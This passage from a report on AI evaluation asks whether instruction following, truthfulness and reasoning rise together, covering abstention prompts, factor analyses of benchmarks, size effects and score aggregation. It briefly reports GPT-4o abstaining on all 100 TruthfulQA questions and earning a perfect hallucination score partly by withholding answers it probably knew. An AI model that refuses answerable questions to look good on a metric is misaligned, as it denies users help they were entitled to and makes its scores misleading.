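The released stages of Tülu 3 mostly suggest that training a model to follow instructions does not make it more likely to accept presuppositions, even if accepting them is a kind of obedience. Kirichenko and colleagues found that accuracy and abstention both tended to rise with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, and with a further stage based on people's preferences. The exception was questions with missing details, on which abstention fell sharply during fine-tuning. They suspect that the training data contained few such examples.

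Training narrowly on constraints seems to do little damage to a model's knowledge. In the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, rewarding a model for meeting constraints lowered its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, by only about two points. But MMLU has no "I don't know" option, so it wouldn't detect a greater willingness to guess.

### Telling a model to abstain

Models can also be instructed to be truthful. Hintsanen told three OpenAI models to abstain when their evidence was insufficient, and tested them on 50 questions. Ten had an answer in the supplied documents. The other 40 had no answer there, had contradictory sources, or came with pressure to sound confident.

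| Model | Hallucinated without the instruction | Hallucinated with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% |

The downside was that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. These models are old, and the test is too small to measure precisely how often models decline questions they could answer. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain also raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without significantly increasing unnecessary abstentions.

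An instruction can't add knowledge, so gains like these must come from a change in willingness to answer. They also depend on how well the model obeys the instruction. In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models the same instruction and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, but no documents. GPT-4o abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because the model had been given no evidence. GPT-4o, the more obedient model, therefore got a perfect score partly by withholding answers it probably knew.

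## Across many models, do the three dimensions rise together?

Models that reason better also tend to follow instructions better, at least in comparisons that range from very weak to very strong models. This can be true even though training a model for reasoning made it worse at following instructions in some experiments. It is less clear whether truthfulness also rises, because the largest recent comparison has no test that scores a wrong answer differently from "I don't know".

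### How factor analysis works

Suppose researchers give ten tests to many models and find that models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Ten tests make 45 pairs, so there are 45 correlations to explain. They can use factor analysis to estimate how few hidden quantities, called factors, could account for these correlations.

With one factor, and with each test's scores rescaled to have the same average and spread, the score of model i on test j is

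scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's level on the factor, and λⱼ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is everything specific to that test, including luck. Under this formula, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If the real correlations don't fit these products, the researchers add a second factor.

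Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Researchers name the factor by looking at which tests have high loadings, but the method doesn't identify the cause, which could be anything that raises many scores at once.

### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores that Artificial Analysis had published for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It used parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random data, to decide how many factors to keep. This left one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

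| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Share from the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work through a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
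| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.768 | 59% |

Only IFBench was designed to test instruction following. Its loading implies a correlation of about 0.81 with GPQA Diamond (0.861 × 0.943), so the models in this analysis that followed constraints better also tended to answer more hard science questions correctly.

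None of the ten benchmarks measures hallucination separately from accuracy. Several require factual knowledge, but they score a wrong answer and an abstention the same. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show whether stronger models are better at declining questions they can't answer. The comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 showed that models with similar Intelligence Index scores can differ widely in this respect.

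Even for instruction following, the correlation is less useful for choosing between the best models, because they differ much less in general ability than the full set of 156 does. If the spread of general ability among frontier models were a third as wide, and the test-specific part of each score varied as much as before, the correlation between IFBench and GPQA Diamond would drop from 0.81 to about 0.34. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.7 ranked so much lower on IFBench than on the Intelligence Index.

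The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on a visual puzzle that requires completing a grid of shapes. The models' scores on it barely correlated (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. An analysis that included more tests like this one might not have found a single factor.

### Studies that found more factors

Earlier work on much weaker models produced a different answer. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and named them as follows: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

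These factors don't match the three dimensions in this report. No task tested whether models follow constraints such as a word limit, and truthfulness had no factor of its own. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a very high loading on the reasoning factor, alongside school mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model has to use reasoning to reject a familiar but false answer.

The three factors were also not independent. Reasoning and comprehension correlated at 0.51, so models strong in one tended to be strong in the other. The statistical fit was poor, as might be expected with only two more models than tasks. One common fit index was 0.70, below the minimum of 0.90 that researchers usually want.

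Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. One of them, "truthful instruction generation", seems to combine two of the dimensions. But its highest listed loading is only 0.33, so even on the test with that loading, the factor accounts for about a tenth of the differences between models' scores. The version of TruthfulQA in which models write out their answers belonged with this factor, whereas the 2023 study grouped TruthfulQA with reasoning.

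The method required the eight factors to be uncorrelated with one another, so they are not evidence that the abilities are unrelated. The number of factors a study reports depends on how many models and tasks it has, how varied the tasks are, and which rule the researchers use to stop adding factors. One factor for ten benchmarks and eight factors for 44 tasks can therefore both be reasonable summaries.

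### How much of the factor is model size?

If larger models do better on nearly every test, a general factor could measure little more than model size. Kearns (2025) makes this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems.

A standard analysis gave five factors. One of them, the general factor, accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

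The results suggest that model size explains only part of why scores rise together. More than half of the variation in the dominant factor was unrelated to the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in how their developers trained them afterwards, and any of these differences could raise many scores together.

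Kearns also found that the dominant factor split into two of similar importance in a statistical model that included size. The same split appeared without size once the scores had been transformed to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they rise. The two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37% of the explained variance without size, and 41% and 36% with it. The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have caused the split.

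The thesis can't answer the question for the best models of late 2026, because their developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. It also covers only one of the three dimensions. The scoring program took whichever option letter the model assigned the highest probability, so a model couldn't abstain or break a format.

### Four invented models

Size can make two abilities rise together across models even when training trades one for the other within each model. Suppose a developer releases a small model and a large one, each with and without extra training in reasoning:

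| Model | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 40 |
| Small, extra training | 40 | 34 |
| Large | 70 | 80 |
| Large, extra training | 80 | 74 |

The large models beat the small ones on both reasoning and instruction following, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.92. A factor analysis of many such models would produce one strong factor. But at each size, the extra training raised reasoning by 10 points and lowered instruction following by 6.

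Subtracting the average for each model size reveals the trade-off. The small models averaged 35 on reasoning and 37 on instruction following. The untrained one was 5 below average on reasoning and 3 above on instruction following, while the trained one was 5 above and 3 below. The large models show the same differences, so the correlation is −1 once size is removed.

The correlation of 0.92 helps someone choose among existing models, but a developer deciding whether to add the training needs to consider the 6-point loss. The developer might not notice that loss between releases, because replacing the small model with the large trained one raises both scores, even though the large model would have followed instructions better without the training.

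In the MathIF training experiment, fine-tuning on long step-by-step solutions improved a model's mathematics and halved its compliance with instructions, a change similar to the difference between one row of this table and the next. The result does not imply that larger reasoning models should follow instructions less well than smaller ones.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Comparing two versions of the same model removes the effect of size without statistical adjustment. Arda and colleagues did this for 81 pairs, each with a base model and a version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. Their method, SkillEval, estimates a model's mastery of 100 narrow skills, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

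On average, the tuned versions scored more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Most of the differences were too small or inconsistent to distinguish from chance, so the similar counts don't establish an even trade. After a correction for testing 100 skills at once, 14 differences could still be distinguished from chance. Eleven were gains, mostly in instruction following, and three were losses of at most 0.06. On skills that came mainly from IFEval, the average gain was 0.126.

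Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved the skills it targeted, with little harm to the others. The 86 skills without a clear difference may still have changed, and the pairs aren't enough to tell which part of the tuning was responsible. None of the five benchmarks behind the estimates rewards abstention, so a tuned model that guessed more often would not have scored worse for it.

The 2023 study's results are less favourable. Across its 29 models, tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse prediction of ordinary text (−0.50), and Burnell and colleagues warn that improving one ability might impair others. However, only eight of the models were tuned, and the study didn't match them with their own base versions. Most users also don't ask models to predict ordinary text, such as the next word of a tweet.

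### Different models succeed on different questions

Two models with the same total score can fail on different questions. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running 21 models from 2025 or earlier on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. It then estimated how well a perfect selector would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to get it right.

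| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect selector | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-IFEval (instruction following) | 80.0% | 87.4% | 37% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 98.8% | 99.5% | 57% |
| LiveBench-Reasoning | 92.4% | 96.2% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.0% | 99.0% | 83% |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 54% |

The 54% figure weights all benchmarks equally, even those on which the best model made hardly any errors. On TruthfulQA, removing 57% of the errors added only 0.7 points. Average accuracy rose by 6.4 points, cutting the average error rate by about 36%.

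These figures are hard to estimate because luck inflates the best of many noisy results. If 21 models each had a 50% chance on a question and answered it ten times, the luckiest would typically get about eight right. A naive calculation would give the selector a score of 79%, even though no choice of model could do better than 50%. Fowler and colleagues correct for this by estimating what the result would be with many more attempts, though they acknowledge that ten attempts leave the estimate uncertain.

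The selector is also hypothetical, since it knows in advance which model will succeed. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters. A selector that could be built gives a smaller gain. When Arda and colleagues used their skill profiles to choose among 3,811 models for each question, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model.

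They also report that on 38% of 1,905 test questions, at least one model with 13 billion parameters or fewer was right where the strongest model was wrong. Guessing must explain some of this, because if ten models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

All of this is consistent with a strong general factor. The factor describes which models get higher total scores, and a model with a higher total can still miss questions that a weaker model answers correctly.

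### One average, a profile or a minimum standard

An evaluator who has measured all three dimensions still has to decide how to report them. These are invented scores for three models:

| Model | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 | 96 | 82 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 74 | 92 | 71 | 79 |

A has the highest average and C has the lowest. If truthfulness counts for half of the total and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, A scores 75, B scores 80 and C scores 82, so the ranking reverses. If the evaluator instead requires at least 75 on every dimension, only B passes.

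In an average, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for a general ranking such as the Intelligence Index, as long as readers know the weights. But readers can't tell from A's average that it scored low on truthfulness.

A profile lists each model's scores separately. It often gives no overall winner, as here, where no model beats another on all three dimensions, but readers can apply their own weights, which they can't do from the average alone. Maimon and colleagues give a real example from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Two models had nearly equal ratings, 1322 and 1316, but clearly different strengths across the eight factors. Across 13 models, Arena ratings rose with the average of the eight factors but were only weakly related to precision and graduate-level reasoning, perhaps because voters find those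 hard to check.

A minimum standard suits cases where strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure. Each test needs its own minimum, because 75% on IFBench and 75% on a recall test don't represent equally good performance. A minimum also means that a small difference in score can decide whether a model passes or fails. On a 300-prompt test, a model that meets the constraints 76% of the time in the long run would score below a 75% minimum about one time in three. An evaluator could reduce such errors by using more prompts or by treating scores close to the minimum as undecided.

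The limit is easier to choose when it is stated in terms of harm. For example, a limit of five wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience would exclude Claude Fable 5.2, despite its top net score, but not Gemini 4 Carbon.
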